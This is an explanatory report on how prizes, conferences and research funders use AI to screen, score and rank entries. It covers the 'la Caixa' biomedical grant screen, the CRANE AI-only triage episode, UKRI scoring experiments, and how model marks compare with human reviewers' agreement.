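# Using AI to judge prizes, papers and grants, and where human reading should be required

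## How entries are selected, and why organisers are turning to AI

Literary prizes, academic conferences and research funders all choose a few texts from a large number of entries. Until recently, people did all the reading. Some organisers now give part of it to language models, AI systems such as Claude, GPT or Gemini that read and write text, while others assure entrants that no AI system will judge their work. Both groups have more entries than their readers can comfortably handle, and several organisers have seen the number double within a few years.

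### From entry to decision

Selection usually has five steps: an eligibility check, a first reading, scoring, discussion and a decision. Prizes, conferences and funders differ mainly in who reads the entries and how many the final judges see.

The Commonwealth Short Story Prize is a large example of a literary prize. According to the Commonwealth Foundation's *Commonwealth Short Story Prize* web page, it takes unpublished stories of 2,000 to 5,000 words from Commonwealth citizens aged 18 or over. First readers, who decide which entries reach the judges, assess the stories anonymously over several rounds. Other readers assess stories in languages such as Bengali and Swahili and pick the best for translation. A longlist of about 200 then goes to a chair and five judges, one from each Commonwealth region, who choose a shortlist of around 25, then five regional winners, then one overall winner.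 The 2026 prize drew 7,806 entries, and fewer than 200 reached the longlist, according to the Commonwealth Foundation's *Longlisted stories for the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026). First readers turned down the rest, so the named judges saw under 3% of the stories.

At a large conference, specialists read every paper that reaches full review, and the people who decide rely largely on their reviews. In computer science, conferences publish full papers and can be as prestigious as journals. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the hierarchy at ICML, one of the biggest machine learning conferences. In 2026 it had 17,886 reviewers, some of whom had to serve because they had submitted papers. Above them were 1,728 area chairs, senior researchers who weigh a paper's reviews and recommend a decision. Another 251 senior area chairs went over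 the borderline cases, and four programme chairs oversaw the process. ICML accepted 26.6% of its submissions.

The AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence reviews papers in two phases. A paper gets at least two human reviews in the first phase. Only papers that the senior committee promotes get more reviews and a chance for their authors to reply. Organisers can also reject a paper before any reviewer sees it, which is called desk rejection. Verma notes in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (2026) that AAAI's organisers removed papers that named their authors or ran over the length limit.

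Grant calls rely on two sets of experts. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure for open calls at UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which oversees the British government's research funding. Academics from outside the panel review individual proposals and score them from 1 to 6. Proposals with a low average are rejected. Panel members then read several of the remaining proposals each and give them provisional scores from 0 to 10, which some panels use to reject more proposals. Finally, the panel meets, agrees a score for each proposal still under consideration and ranks them, without knowing how many will be funded.

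Panel members see the reviewers' marks and comments before they give their own. If a machine replaced a reviewer, the panel would see its mark too, and that could influence every later judgement.

### The jobs an AI system can do

"Using AI to judge" can mean at least five different jobs.

- A screener removes some entries before anyone reads them in full. Organisers call this first pass triage. The Spanish foundation "la Caixa" uses language models to pick out grant proposals with little chance of success, and people then make a quick check for mistakes.
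- A scorer gives each entry a mark. Organisers can use the marks to rank the entries, or let one stand in for one of several human marks.
- An additional reviewer writes a critique that sits beside the human ones, as at AAAI in its 2026 round, where the AI reviews carried a label and no score.
- A summariser condenses the reviews that people have written, for whoever has to decide.
- A final judge picks winners or turns entries away, and no person goes over the verdict.

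Funders are interested in a wider range of uses than this, many of them clerical. Tom Stafford works with the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), which partners with funders to study how research funding works. In *Funder experimentation with AI*, Stafford (2026) lists the uses that came up in a project with 13 funders. The list includes screening and prioritising applications and summarising reviewers' comments, but also verifying eligibility, detecting duplicate applications, matching proposals to suitable reviewers, and checking the quality of reviewers' comments.

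### How a language model scores a text

The organiser gives the model the judging criteria and the text of the entry, and asks for a mark, often with written reasons. Thelwall and colleagues did this with 2,267 proposals from four UKRI calls in 2023. They told the model that it was an expert academic reviewer and listed the funder's published criteria, such as whether the work is timely, the method is feasible and the team has the right experience. They wrote a long and a short version of this instruction and five slightly different wordings of the request, then averaged the resulting marks, of which there were up to ten per proposal from each model.

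Averaging scores from several runs helps because a language model's output is partly random, so the same proposal can get a 4 on one run and a 5 on the next. If it gets a 4 four times and a 5 once, the average of 4.2 suggests that it is slightly better than a plain 4, which no single run could have shown. Changing the wording slightly each time, while keeping the meaning, makes the runs more varied and the average more informative.

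A model's marks still can't be treated as equivalent to a reviewer's. In one of the four calls, the human reviewers gave an average of 4.37, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.82. The best-performing model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, averaged 4.70, with a standard deviation of 0.29. The model was more generous and gave most proposals similar marks, so Thelwall and colleagues ignore the marks themselves and use only the resulting ranking of the proposals.

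Verma's team found the same generosity to a greater degree. It gave six OpenAI models 137 papers from a 2017 computational linguistics conference and instructed them to follow the field's own reviewer guidelines. Each model produced three reviews per paper, with marks from 1 to 5 on nine criteria. Four of the models accepted nearly every paper, and the other two, o3 and GPT-5, accepted about two-thirds. The conference itself had accepted fewer than a quarter. The team set no target acceptance rate, which may explain part of the gap, and all six models are now well behind the best available. Still, an organiser who asks a model whether each entry is good enough may end up with far too many acceptances. It is safer to have the model rank the entries and let people set the cutoff.

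### The rise in entries

Submissions have grown fastest at conferences. AAAI received about 15,000 for 2025 and more than 30,000 for 2026, according to Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*. The organisers recruited a committee of over 28,000 people, nearly three times the size of the previous one, and Biswas and colleagues worry that such fast growth will bring in less experienced reviewers. Between 2023 and 2026, submissions to ICML rose from 6,538 to 24,661, and submissions to CHI, a leading conference on how people interact with computers, rose from 3,182 to 6,730.

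For grants, the broadest figures come from a survey of 12 funders in six countries by Geraint Rees of University College London and James Wilsdon, RoRI's director. RoRI's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* reports that applications rose by 17% between 2022 and 2024 and by 57% between 2022 and 2025, which implies a rise of about a third in 2025 alone. Individual increases varied widely around the average, from 14% for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships to 142% for the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships.

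The rise has continued since. The European Research Council (ERC), which funds basic research across the EU, received 4,807 proposals for the 2026 round of its Starting Grants for early-career scientists, up 22.4% (ERC, *Starting Grants 2026 applications*, 2025). A year later it received 7,710, a further rise of 60%. Research POP's *ERC Starting Grant Applications Rise by 60%* (2026) projects a success rate of about 4.8%, down from 8.8%. Growth has been less steady in the ERC's scheme for established researchers, which drew 3,458 proposals in 2026. That was 37% more than two years earlier but only 3.9% more than the previous year (ERC, 2026).

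Some funders are awarding fewer grants while receiving more applications. UKRI's applications have risen by more than 80% in seven years while the number of grants it funds has halved, according to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI*. On those figures, an application's chance of success is little more than a quarter of what it was, and the fall in grants alone would have halved it.

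Funders that want faster decisions have a reason to automate even when applications fall. In July 2026 UKRI set out to make funding decisions 50% faster, partly by using AI, as Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions* (2026) reported. In September UKRI (2026) announced changes to grant assessment, which it said would speed up decisions and respond to generative AI.

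The Commonwealth Short Story Prize has not had a surge in entries like AAAI's. It received a record 7,920 entries in 2025, almost 10% more than in 2024, according to Scoop's *2025 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Shortlist Announced*. Entries fell slightly in 2026. Nearly 8,000 stories is still a lot for any group of people to read.

### How much of the rise comes from AI

None of these figures shows what share of the growth is due to AI. Wilsdon thinks it "likely that a significant portion" of the growth in grant applications comes from generative AI, because the increases begin soon after the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. But in their *Nature* article, quoted in Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026), he and Rees write more cautiously that it is "not yet possible to pinpoint exactly whether or how" AI explains the changes. The timing argument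 is not very strong by itself, because most of the growth came in 2025, the third year after the launch. That could reflect better tools and wider use of them, or something else that changed in 2025.

There is good evidence that applicants use AI tools. Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models*, compared the vocabulary of American grant abstracts from 2021 with versions rewritten by a GPT model, and used the differences to estimate how many sentences in later abstracts a language model had altered. The estimate was stable until late 2022 and rose sharply from 2023. Abstracts fell into two groups, one with almost no sign of AI and one with signs in roughly 10% to 15% of the text. Using AI may also help applicants win grants. At the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, heavier use was associated with a success rate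 about four percentage points higher, even when comparing proposals by the same researcher. There was no such link at the National Science Foundation. Qian and colleagues did not measure whether the same people now submit more proposals.

The argument for expecting more applications is that AI makes them cheaper to produce. In Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded*, Rees argues that with AI agents, which carry out a task over many steps with little supervision, "the marginal cost of producing an application falls to zero". Easier access to competent writing would also explain why the proportion of applications below the funders' quality threshold fell from 20% in 2018 to 5% in 2025. But ChatGPT was released four years after 2018, so part of the improvement may predate the tools.

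There are other causes too. The ERC's 60% jump came in the year it opened Starting Grants to people up to ten years past their doctorate, instead of two to seven. Daily Baltic's *ERC starter grant success rate set to fall below 5%* (2026) says that the new rule brought in thousands more researchers, though the ERC's president, Maria Leptin, also pointed to language models. The rule cannot explain the rises of 13% and 22% in the two rounds before it. Salmon's *the challenges of grant assessment reform* (2026) adds that finances in Britain are tighter, and that with fewer funding opportunities in some areas, universities and researchers are under more pressure to win the ones that remain. AAAI and ICML are conferences about AI, which has been attracting people and money throughout these years, so they would probably have grown even if every author still wrote unaided.

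AI-assisted writing very probably accounts for some of the rise in grant applications, but nobody yet knows how much. An organiser who attributes the whole increase to AI will misjudge what a ban on AI writing could achieve.

### Writing, advising, deciding

Disputes about AI in competitions often mix up three questions: whether AI may write entries, whether it may advise the judges, and whether it may make the final decision. An organiser can answer each differently.

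Since July 2025, the NIH has refused to treat applications "substantially developed by AI" as the applicants' own original work. This rule concerns how applications are written, so it would make just as much sense at a funder whose reviewers used AI every day. Rees and Wilsdon take nearly the opposite position. They consider bans on AI writing impossible to enforce, and they want funders to use AI themselves to compare and shortlist applicants. The foundation that runs the Commonwealth prize says that real people read the entries at every stage, yet in 2026 it faced allegations that AI had written the winning stories. It upheld the results after a month-long review and postponed the opening of the next prize to January 2027 while it looks at its rules.

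ICML's 2026 rules allowed some reviewers to use a language model and barred the rest from using one at all. Those allowed to use one could have it help them understand a paper or polish a review they had written, but they could not ask it for the paper's strengths and weaknesses.

In Britain in September 2026, CRANE, an academic network running a cybersecurity call with UKRI money, used an AI tool to reject half of the proposals before any person had read them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). This triage would have been the only assessment those proposals received, but researchers objected, and in October CRANE said it would look again at all the applications, as Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by 'AI triage' to be reassessed* (2026) reported.

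## Screening out applications before full review

Journals already use software to check submissions before experts read them. The publisher Frontiers, for example, has a tool that helps editors look for plagiarism, manipulated figures, poor language and conflicts of interest. An editor can usually verify such findings quickly. It is much harder to verify a prediction that a grant proposal is too weak to deserve an expert's time, because the only test is to have experts assess the proposal anyway. The "la Caixa" Foundation in Barcelona has let AI make such predictions since 2022, with people checking them. The British network CRANE let AI make them in 2026 without a human check.

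### The cost of a wrong rejection

Removing a strong entry at screening is a much worse mistake than letting a weak one through. Reviewers lose some time on a weak entry before rejecting it, but nobody looks at a removed entry again, so no later stage can correct the mistake and the organiser never learns of it.

The miss rate is the share of worthy entries that a screen wrongly removes. Suppose a prize receives 2,000 stories, of which 100 deserve a place on the longlist, and a screen removes 400 stories, including 5 of the good ones. Its miss rate is 5%. The share of rejections that were wrong, here 5 of 400 or 1.25%, is a much less useful figure for an organiser to report, because most entries to a competitive prize fail anyway. A screen that removed 400 stories at random would lose about 20 of the 100 good ones, but about 95% of its rejections would still be correct.

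A funder can't tell from its final awards whether the screen rejected better applications. If it has money for 34 grants, it will award about 34 either way, and the winners will probably look strong because there are usually more good proposals than the budget can cover.

### How the "la Caixa" screen works

The foundation uses its screen in CaixaResearch Health, a biomedical programme for Spain and Portugal that offers three-year grants of up to €1 million. About 200 outside experts review the proposals remotely and score them from 1 to 8. Around 80 projects go on to interviews. Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues (2024) describe the screen and its first two years in *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals*. They work for the foundation or for the two firms that supplied the system, but they are frank about the failures.

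The screen uses three small language models that work independently. They specialise in biomedical text and are of an older type that sorts documents into categories but can't hold a conversation or explain its classifications. The developers trained them on the full text of past proposals and the reviewers' scores, leaving out applicants' personal details. Each model learned to put a proposal in a bottom, middle or top class. In 2023, the bottom class meant a score below 5.54 and the top class a score above 6.19.

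The system flags a proposal only if all three models put it in the bottom class. Two members of the programme's earlier selection committees then look at it. If either has a reasonable doubt about removing it, the proposal goes to peer review like the rest. One reason for this human check is that European data protection law restricts decisions made by machines alone.

The "la Caixa" models have no judging criteria and only detect statistical similarities between a new proposal and old ones that scored well or badly. In the UKRI experiment, by contrast, Thelwall's team gave a general-purpose model the funder's criteria. To give the checkers more information, the "la Caixa" developers also run the models on each section separately, and on the whole proposal with one section left out. They present the results as "quality scores", although each score is the probability that the text does *not*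 belong in the bottom class. One proposal's score rose when they left out its section on ethical and social issues. A checker can see from this which section affected the score, but not whether anything is wrong with that section.

The method also needs a large archive of proposals with a similar structure, scored on stable criteria. The foundation considered a similar screen for its innovation programme, but it had too little data, and the proposals and criteria varied too much. A new prize or a one-off call would have the same problem.

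### The 2022 shadow run

Before relying on the models, the foundation tested them in a shadow run, in which the organiser records the AI's verdicts without using them and later compares them with the real outcome. All 546 eligible proposals in the 2022 round went through ordinary peer review. All three models flagged the same 116 proposals, and at least one model flagged 216. The checkers received all 216, plus 13 that no model had flagged, and knew that the pile was mixed. They restored 30 of the 116. In a live round, the other 86 would not have gone on to full review.

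None of the 30 restored proposals reached an interview. However, two projects that the checkers had agreed to discard won grants. All three models had flagged one of them, so a live screen would have eliminated it. The other was among the 13 unflagged proposals, so a live screen would have sent it straight to peer review, and only the checkers misjudged it. Both projects were very different from what the programme normally funds. The remote reviewers disagreed about the flagged one because some thought its impact would be too local.

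The miss rate depends on how many projects won. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues report a success rate of 5% to 7% in the programme's most recent rounds, which would mean around 30 winners in 2022. Losing one of them gives a miss rate of about 3%. Removing 86 proposals at random would have lost about five winners, so the screen did much better than chance. But with so few winners, the estimate is imprecise, and the true miss rate could be anywhere from well under 1% to about 17%.

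This calculation treats the funded projects as the worthy ones, but the foundation's own experts often disagree about which projects are worthy. In the 2020 round, proposals moved an average of 3.79 places out of 12 between the remote review and the interviews. The remote scores, which the models learn from, are therefore only a rough guide to which proposals are funded. A shadow run can show how often a screen would have overturned the usual result, but it can't detect good proposals that both the screen and the reviewers rejected.

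### The live rounds

The foundation began using the screen in 2023. Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, a digest of a report in *Nature*, gives the figures for 2025.

| Round | Proposals | Flagged by all three models | Restored by people | Removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (shadow run) | 546 | 116 | 30 | 86, on paper only | 16% |
| 2023 | 493 | 98 | 35 | 63 | 13% |
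| 2025 | 714 | 122 | 46 | 76 | 11% |

In 2023, one of the 35 restored proposals reached an interview, and it did not win a grant. Across the first two rounds, the checkers restored 65 proposals; only that one reached an interview, and none were funded. If those 65 had been typical of all applications, about ten would have reached an interview. The models seem able to identify proposals that this programme is unlikely to fund.

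The human check has a weaker record. The checkers overruled the models in about three cases out of ten, but none of the proposals they rescued in those two rounds went on to win. The models flagged one eventual winner, and both checkers agreed with the flag. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues argue that the results highlight the checkers' importance in rescuing wrongly flagged proposals, but these rounds provide no evidence that the check lowers the miss rate. It may still be worthwhile, since it makes the screen more cautious and makes somebody responsible for each rejection.

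The foundation can say very little about the 63 proposals removed in 2023 and the 76 removed in 2025, because no specialist reviewed them. Inés Bouzón-Arnáiz of the foundation told *Nature* that the screen removes proposals that have "no chance of being finally selected". The shadow run contradicts this, since one proposal that the screen would have removed was selected.

The foundation justifies the screen as a way to reduce its reviewers' workload. Bouzón-Arnáiz says that good reviewers are hard to find and refuse if there is too much to read, and that some had complained about being sent immature proposals. The saving is fairly small, though. In a separate call for healthcare research, the "la Caixa" Foundation sends each proposal to three reviewers, or four if they disagree. If CaixaResearch Health also uses three, then removing 76 proposals in 2025 saved 228 full reviews but required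 244 quick readings by the checkers. The screen is worthwhile if a quick reading takes ten minutes and a full review takes half a day, but not if the checkers read carefully.

### What the checkers said

After the 2022 trial, the foundation showed the checkers the full results at a workshop. Among other doubts, the checkers said that knowing an algorithm had already discarded a proposal could bias them against it. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues agree that this is a real problem. Checkers may have to explain why they overruled the machine, but they don't have to justify accepting its recommendation. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues think this may be why two people rejected the funded project. Research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, gives further reason to take the worry seriously.

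The checkers discussed whether it would be better not to know which proposals were candidates for removal. The foundation objected that they would then have to assess each proposal as thoroughly as a reviewer, which would defeat the purpose. It preferred to remind them that wrongly restoring a proposal does much less harm than wrongly removing one. That is true, but the checkers in the trial could restore anything they had doubts about, and they still let two winners go. The foundation had already tried a middle way, which was to mix a few unflagged proposals into the pile. This adds little work and gives the organiser an independent measure of how well the checkers recognise a good proposal. In 2022, the 13 unflagged proposals exposed one of the two errors.

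Another concern was that the models may learn the preferences of a small group of experts if the same people review proposals every year. Even without names in the data, the models might pick up a bias against women or people writing in a second language. The foundation had looked for systematic bias by gender and geography in its past evaluations and found none. It was also trying to vary its reviewers more, and accepted that the models would still need monitoring.

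Many checkers doubted that the system was worth the trouble for a programme of this size, and some suggested a lottery among the proposals that pass the first screening. A lottery would take little work and would treat unusual proposals no worse than ordinary ones. The foundation replied that about 30% of the proposals reaching peer review are still immature, so a lottery might fund some of them. It also thinks the interviews matter too much to give up, and it hopes to use the screen on larger programmes, where the savings would be greater.

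Applicants had no way to challenge a removal. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues call this their major concern, because the people who confirm a rejection have read the proposal only superficially and have an incentive to agree with the machine. They recommend an appeal procedure. Carbonell Cortés and Bouzon Arnaiz (2025) reported in *Innovative approaches to improve research assessment* that by July 2025 the foundation was planning a project on explaining the screen's verdicts and on public access to the algorithm. With access, applicants could test a draft before submitting it, but they could also rewrite it until the models stopped flagging it, which might improve the wording more than the research.

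### Why unusual proposals get flagged

A model trained on past scores has no direct way to recognise a good idea. It learns which topics, methods and ways of writing have tended to go with high or low scores, so it favours proposals that resemble earlier successes. An original proposal may have few of the features associated with high scores, either because nobody has proposed anything similar or because its authors come from another field and use different terms. The model is then unlikely to put it in a higher class, however good it is. The foundation told its checkers that the models may flag proposals that are "too special or innovative", and that it was the checkers' job to recognise these.

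*Funding by Algorithm* (Newman-Griffis and colleagues, 2025), a handbook that RoRI produced for research funders, gives the same warning about any system that learns from past successes. The problem can get worse over time. "la Caixa" retrains its models every year, and Carbonell Cortés and colleagues expect to add the proposals the screen removes to the examples of the bottom group, even though no reviewer scored them. If the screen wrongly removes an unusual proposal one year, the models may learn that similar proposals are bad. People are supposed to curate these data, but the people best placed to object to a removal are the ones who approved it.

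Human panels favour the familiar as well. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, imagine two researchers who want to study AI-driven news systems. One works on a widely used English-language system and already has data and preliminary results. The other works on a language with few speakers and might need the first year to make the research possible. A panel could reasonably call the first project more feasible. But if panels keep deciding this way, the less widely spoken language will remain poorly studied because it was poorly studied to begin with. A model trained on those panels' scores would learn the same preference and apply it before anyone could argue for an exception.

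In the "la Caixa" trial, the human screeners were at least as conservative as the models. They rejected both of the unusual projects that later won, while the models had flagged only one. Both projects survived because of the full process, in which specialists reviewed them at length and a panel interviewed the applicants.

An organiser can instead give a general-purpose model such as Claude or GPT a set of criteria and tell it to value originality. The model doesn't need an archive of the funder's past decisions, so it won't necessarily repeat the funder's habits in the same way. Each organiser would have to test whether it recognises original work any better.

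### The CRANE call

CRANE's call for cybersecurity projects opened in June 2026 with about £580,000 to distribute, enough for 11 grants at the maximum of £50,000 each. Proposals could be up to 4,000 words long. The deadline was 31 July, and applicants were to hear the outcome by 11 September, so CRANE had six weeks to find reviewers, assess the proposals and hold a panel meeting.

Applicants had some notice that AI might be used. In its call document, CRANE (2026) told them that it might use AI tools "in initial assessment of proposals". The same sentence said that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews and that the award panel would make the final ranking decisions. The slides for CRANE's (2026) online briefing said that AI might be used in the evaluation "subject to institutional limitations". Neither document named a tool or warned that AI alone could reject a proposal.

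The AI tool then rejected half of the proposals, Times Higher Education reported on 25 September. CRANE and UKRI both drew criticism, and CRANE agreed within ten days to redo the whole review, according to the magazine.

In its call, CRANE promised that reviewers and panel members would assess applications against seven published criteria, and it gave the panel the job of identifying those that were not fundable. For half of the applicants, software did that job instead. CRANE could argue that it had announced the use of AI at this stage and that its panel still ranked the remaining applications, but most applicants would have understood the call differently. CRANE's suggested research topics included how to avoid automation bias and keep meaningful human control when people work with AI. It also welcomed "speculative and adventurous proposals", which a screen is most likely to misjudge.

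The size of the cut matters as much as the absence of a human check, which got the most attention. "la Caixa" removes between a tenth and a sixth of its proposals, and only when three models agree. Removing half means rejecting many proposals of middling quality. The consultancy Technopolis Group points out that the decisive choices in competitive calls are often between middling proposals, which are hard to tell apart.

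A rough calculation shows how quickly the losses grow as a model rejects more proposals. Thelwall and colleagues report that in the UKRI experiment, the rank correlation between the best model's marks and the reviewers' average was 0.26, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means an identical order. If both sets of marks follow a bell curve, and the worthy proposals are the tenth that reviewers rate highest, removing the tenth that the model marks lowest would lose about 3.5% of the worthy proposals. Removing the lowest half would lose about 31%. A much better model, with a correlation of 0.5, would still lose about 15% when removing half. CRANE's tool may have been better or worse than either of these. Thelwall and colleagues suggest using such scores to help identify the weakest proposals for early rejection, among other uses.

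The AI screen probably didn't save CRANE any time, because CRANE had to start the assessment again in October, when the first projects were due to begin. Proposals were at most 4,000 words long, so a person could have read each rejected one in about 20 minutes.

### Sorting into three groups

MIT Solve, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that runs competitions for social ventures, piloted an arrangement between these two. Its AI passed 43% of applications, failed 16% and sent the remaining 41% to people. This directs human attention to the cases where the AI is unsure, which is sensible if its confidence is well founded. The "la Caixa" system instead has people check the confident rejections, because a wrong one could deny an applicant a grant. The miss rate in the MIT Solve pilot depends on the 16%, because people who read only the uncertain group cannot recover a strong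 application that the AI has confidently failed.

Safer screening usually saves less time. Newman-Griffis and colleagues describe a test of machine learning for the Research Excellence Framework, the exercise that guides much of the UK's block funding for university research. The most plausible plan was to accept the computer's score for a journal article only when that score was highly certain. This worked for only a small percentage of articles, so it would have saved assessors little time. The project recommended against using the technology in the 2029 exercise and proposed more trials alongside human scoring.

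### Measuring what a screen loses

To find out how many good entries a screen removes, somebody has to assess removed entries as if the screen did not exist. The two practical ways to do this are a shadow run, as at "la Caixa" in 2022, and an audit sample, in which people read in full a random set of machine-rejected entries while the screen is in use.

Neither the share of flagged proposals that checkers restore nor the number of complaints shows how accurate the screening is. The "la Caixa" checkers restored 38% of the flagged proposals in 2025, but many of those flags may have been right, because checkers are supposed to restore anything they have doubts about, and the earlier rounds suggest that most of what they restore is weak. The flags they uphold can also be wrong, as the funded project that two checkers rejected shows. Complaints are uninformative because rejected applicants can't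 compare their proposals with the ones that passed.

A shadow run gives the most complete evidence because every entry is reviewed as usual, but it saves no work that year. Its results also go out of date. "la Caixa" retrains its models annually, and applicants increasingly write with AI, so a result from 2022 may not hold for 2026. An audit sample takes less work and can be repeated every year. The readers should not know that the screen rejected these entries, and ideally the entries should be mixed with ones that passed. The sample has to be fairly large because strong entries will be rare among the rejected ones.

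Funders with good records can also test a screen on past calls, where they already know the outcome. The Open University is leading a 12-month project of this kind with a £106,000 grant from UKRI, according to its article *KMi nets £106k UKRI grant to put AI in the grant-review driving seat*. The team has access to both funded and unfunded UKRI applications, which outsiders rarely get, and one of the uses it set out to test is the triage of low-quality proposals. Testing on past calls is cheaper than a shadow run and puts no applicant at risk. But the developers must keep the test proposals out of the training data, and old applications may differ from those that people now write with AI. CRANE's call was the main one in the first phase of a new programme, so it probably had few past proposals of its own to test on. It could still have run its tool in the background for one round and compared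 the rejected half with the panel's choices.

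## Scoring and ranking: how far AI marks agree with expert marks

AI marks are useful for removing weak entries or replacing one reviewer only if they rank entries roughly as experts would. In the one large study of recent grant proposals, small models did this slightly worse than a single human reviewer. On conference papers, the best current models seem to do it at least as well as a single reviewer. But human reviewers agree with each other so little that matching one of them is not very demanding.

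### Rank correlation

Researchers usually measure agreement between AI and expert marks with a rank correlation, which compares only the order of the entries. If a model gives every entry one mark too many, the correlation doesn't change.

Suppose one judge ranks five stories in the order A, B, C, D, E and another ranks them B, D, A, E, C. Story A is first on one list and third on the other, a difference of 2, or 4 when squared. The squared differences for B, C, D and E are 1, 4, 4 and 1, so the total is 14. Spearman's formula, the most common one, multiplies this total by 6, divides it by n(n² − 1), where n is the number of entries, and subtracts the result from 1. Here, that gives 1 − 84/120 = 0.3.

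A correlation of 0.3 is weak. The judges chose different winners, and the first judge's third choice was the second judge's last. They put six of the ten possible pairs of stories in the same order, compared with an average of five for two judges ranking at random.

### The study of UK grant proposals

Thelwall and colleagues used AI to score 2,267 proposals from two British research councils, one for the social sciences and one for engineering and the physical sciences. UKRI allowed the proposals to be used only in a secure system cut off from the internet. The team therefore couldn't use commercial models such as Claude and GPT, and instead used six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. All six were small or medium-sized and are much less capable than the best models available now. The models were also given only the vision and approach sections of each application, while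 reviewers had all of it. Agreement with expert scores was therefore probably lower than a funder could get today.

Averaged over ten runs, the marks from the best model, Gemma 3 27B, correlated at 0.26 with the reviewers' average mark. The model's correlation with individual reviewers was 0.19, lower than the 0.24 between two individual reviewers. Its correlation with the average was higher because an average of several marks is less erratic than a single mark, so almost anything will correlate better with it. If two reviewers correlate at 0.24, one reviewer should correlate at about 0.34 with the average of three others, compared with the model's 0.26.

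The model's marks agreed much less with those of the panel members who mark proposals at the next stage. Its marks correlated at 0.14 with those of individual panellists, whose marks correlated at 0.38 with each other. Part of this gap may arise because panellists see the reviewers' marks first, which pulls their own marks together. Thelwall and colleagues also suggest that panellists use the scale more consistently. They consider AI marks too weak to replace experts at the panel stage, but possibly good enough to replace one reviewer at the earlier stage.

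Sandström and Thelwall (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, found similar results with applications for Swedish medical fellowships from 1994. The best correlation between AI and expert marks was 0.33, again with Gemma 3 27B, which is about half the correlation between the reviewers themselves. That result used only titles and summaries, and the correlation fell to 0.24 when the model was given the full text. These figures are imprecise because there were only 142 applications.

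### What a correlation of 0.26 means for a shortlist

A funder that receives 1,000 proposals could remove the 200 that the model marks lowest. If the model's marks and the experts' marks both follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.26, this would remove about 9 of the 100 proposals that the experts would rank highest. Choosing the 200 at random would remove about 20 of them, and using a single human reviewer, with a correlation of 0.34, would remove 6 or 7.

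Even a weak correlation is useful for removing a small share of entries from the bottom, but it is much less useful for choosing between two proposals. Thelwall and colleagues calculate that Gemma would agree with the average reviewer about which of two proposals is better in 57% to 61% of cases, depending on the funding call, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

### How much experts agree with each other

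NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has twice sent a set of papers to two separate committees. In 2014 the committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) concludes that a second committee would have replaced about half of the accepted papers. The two committees' average marks correlated at 0.55.

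The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, and the committees disagreed on 23.0% of them, as Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). The committees accepted 22.7% of papers on average. If they had chosen at random at that rate, they would have disagreed on about 35%. They clearly did better than that, but each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

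Agreement has since declined at ICLR, another large machine learning conference, which makes its reviews public. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, fitted a statistical model to the marks reviewers gave before discussion. The estimated correlation between two readings of the same paper fell from 0.27 for the 2023 conference to 0.19 for 2027, while the number of reviewed papers grew from 4,833 to 40,458. Reviewers gave fewer papers a clearly high mark, so more papers ended up close together near the cutoff, where ordinary differences of opinion decide the outcome. Reviewers did not become more erratic, at least up to 2025. For 2027, ICLR also had fewer reviews per paper and a coarser marking scale. In a simulation of that round, new reviewers would accept only 47% of the papers accepted the first time, and a paper in the top tenth has a one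 in four chance of rejection.

A study that compares an AI system with human marks from after the reviewers have discussed a paper will make human reviewers look better than they are when they work alone. At ICLR 2025, the correlation between two reviewers' marks rose from 0.15 to 0.33 after authors had replied and reviewers had talked. In the NeurIPS experiment, the average marks of two independent committees correlated at 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after it. Discussion seems to bring reviewers closer to their own colleagues without bringing them much closer to an independent committee, which suggests that the rise at ICLR was not progress towards a correct answer.

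### Stronger models on conference papers

The best test of current models is Guo's *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026). In November 2026, Guo gave papers submitted to ICLR 2027 to twenty models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The human reviews were public but the decisions were not, so the models could not have learned the outcome. In the main comparison, Guo checked whether a model's mark or a third human reviewer's mark was closer to the average of two other reviewers' marks.

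The models came closer than the third reviewer did. Claude Opus 5.5 had a correlation of 0.44 on 99 papers, compared with 0.23 for the third reviewer. On another measure of 119 papers, GPT-6.1 Sol had 0.31 and GPT-6 Astra had 0.32, compared with 0.14 for the third reviewer. The models estimated each paper's percentile among all submissions, while reviewers could only choose from four marks, but the models still had an advantage when their percentiles were reduced to four levels. The samples are small, and the margin of error for each of the three main comparisons just includes no difference. Some of the human reviews may also have been partly AI-written, which could make the models look closer to human opinion than they are.

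| Entries and standard | AI model | Model's correlation | One human's correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK grants, one reviewer | Gemma 3 27B | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| UK grants, one panellist | Gemma 3 27B | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| ICLR 2027 papers, average of two reviewers | GPT-6 Astra | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| ICLR 2027 papers, average of two reviewers | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.44 | 0.23 |

The rows for grants and papers differ in too many ways to show how much of the improvement comes from better models. Nobody has yet published a test this large of the strongest models on grant proposals, because funders rarely let confidential applications leave their own systems.

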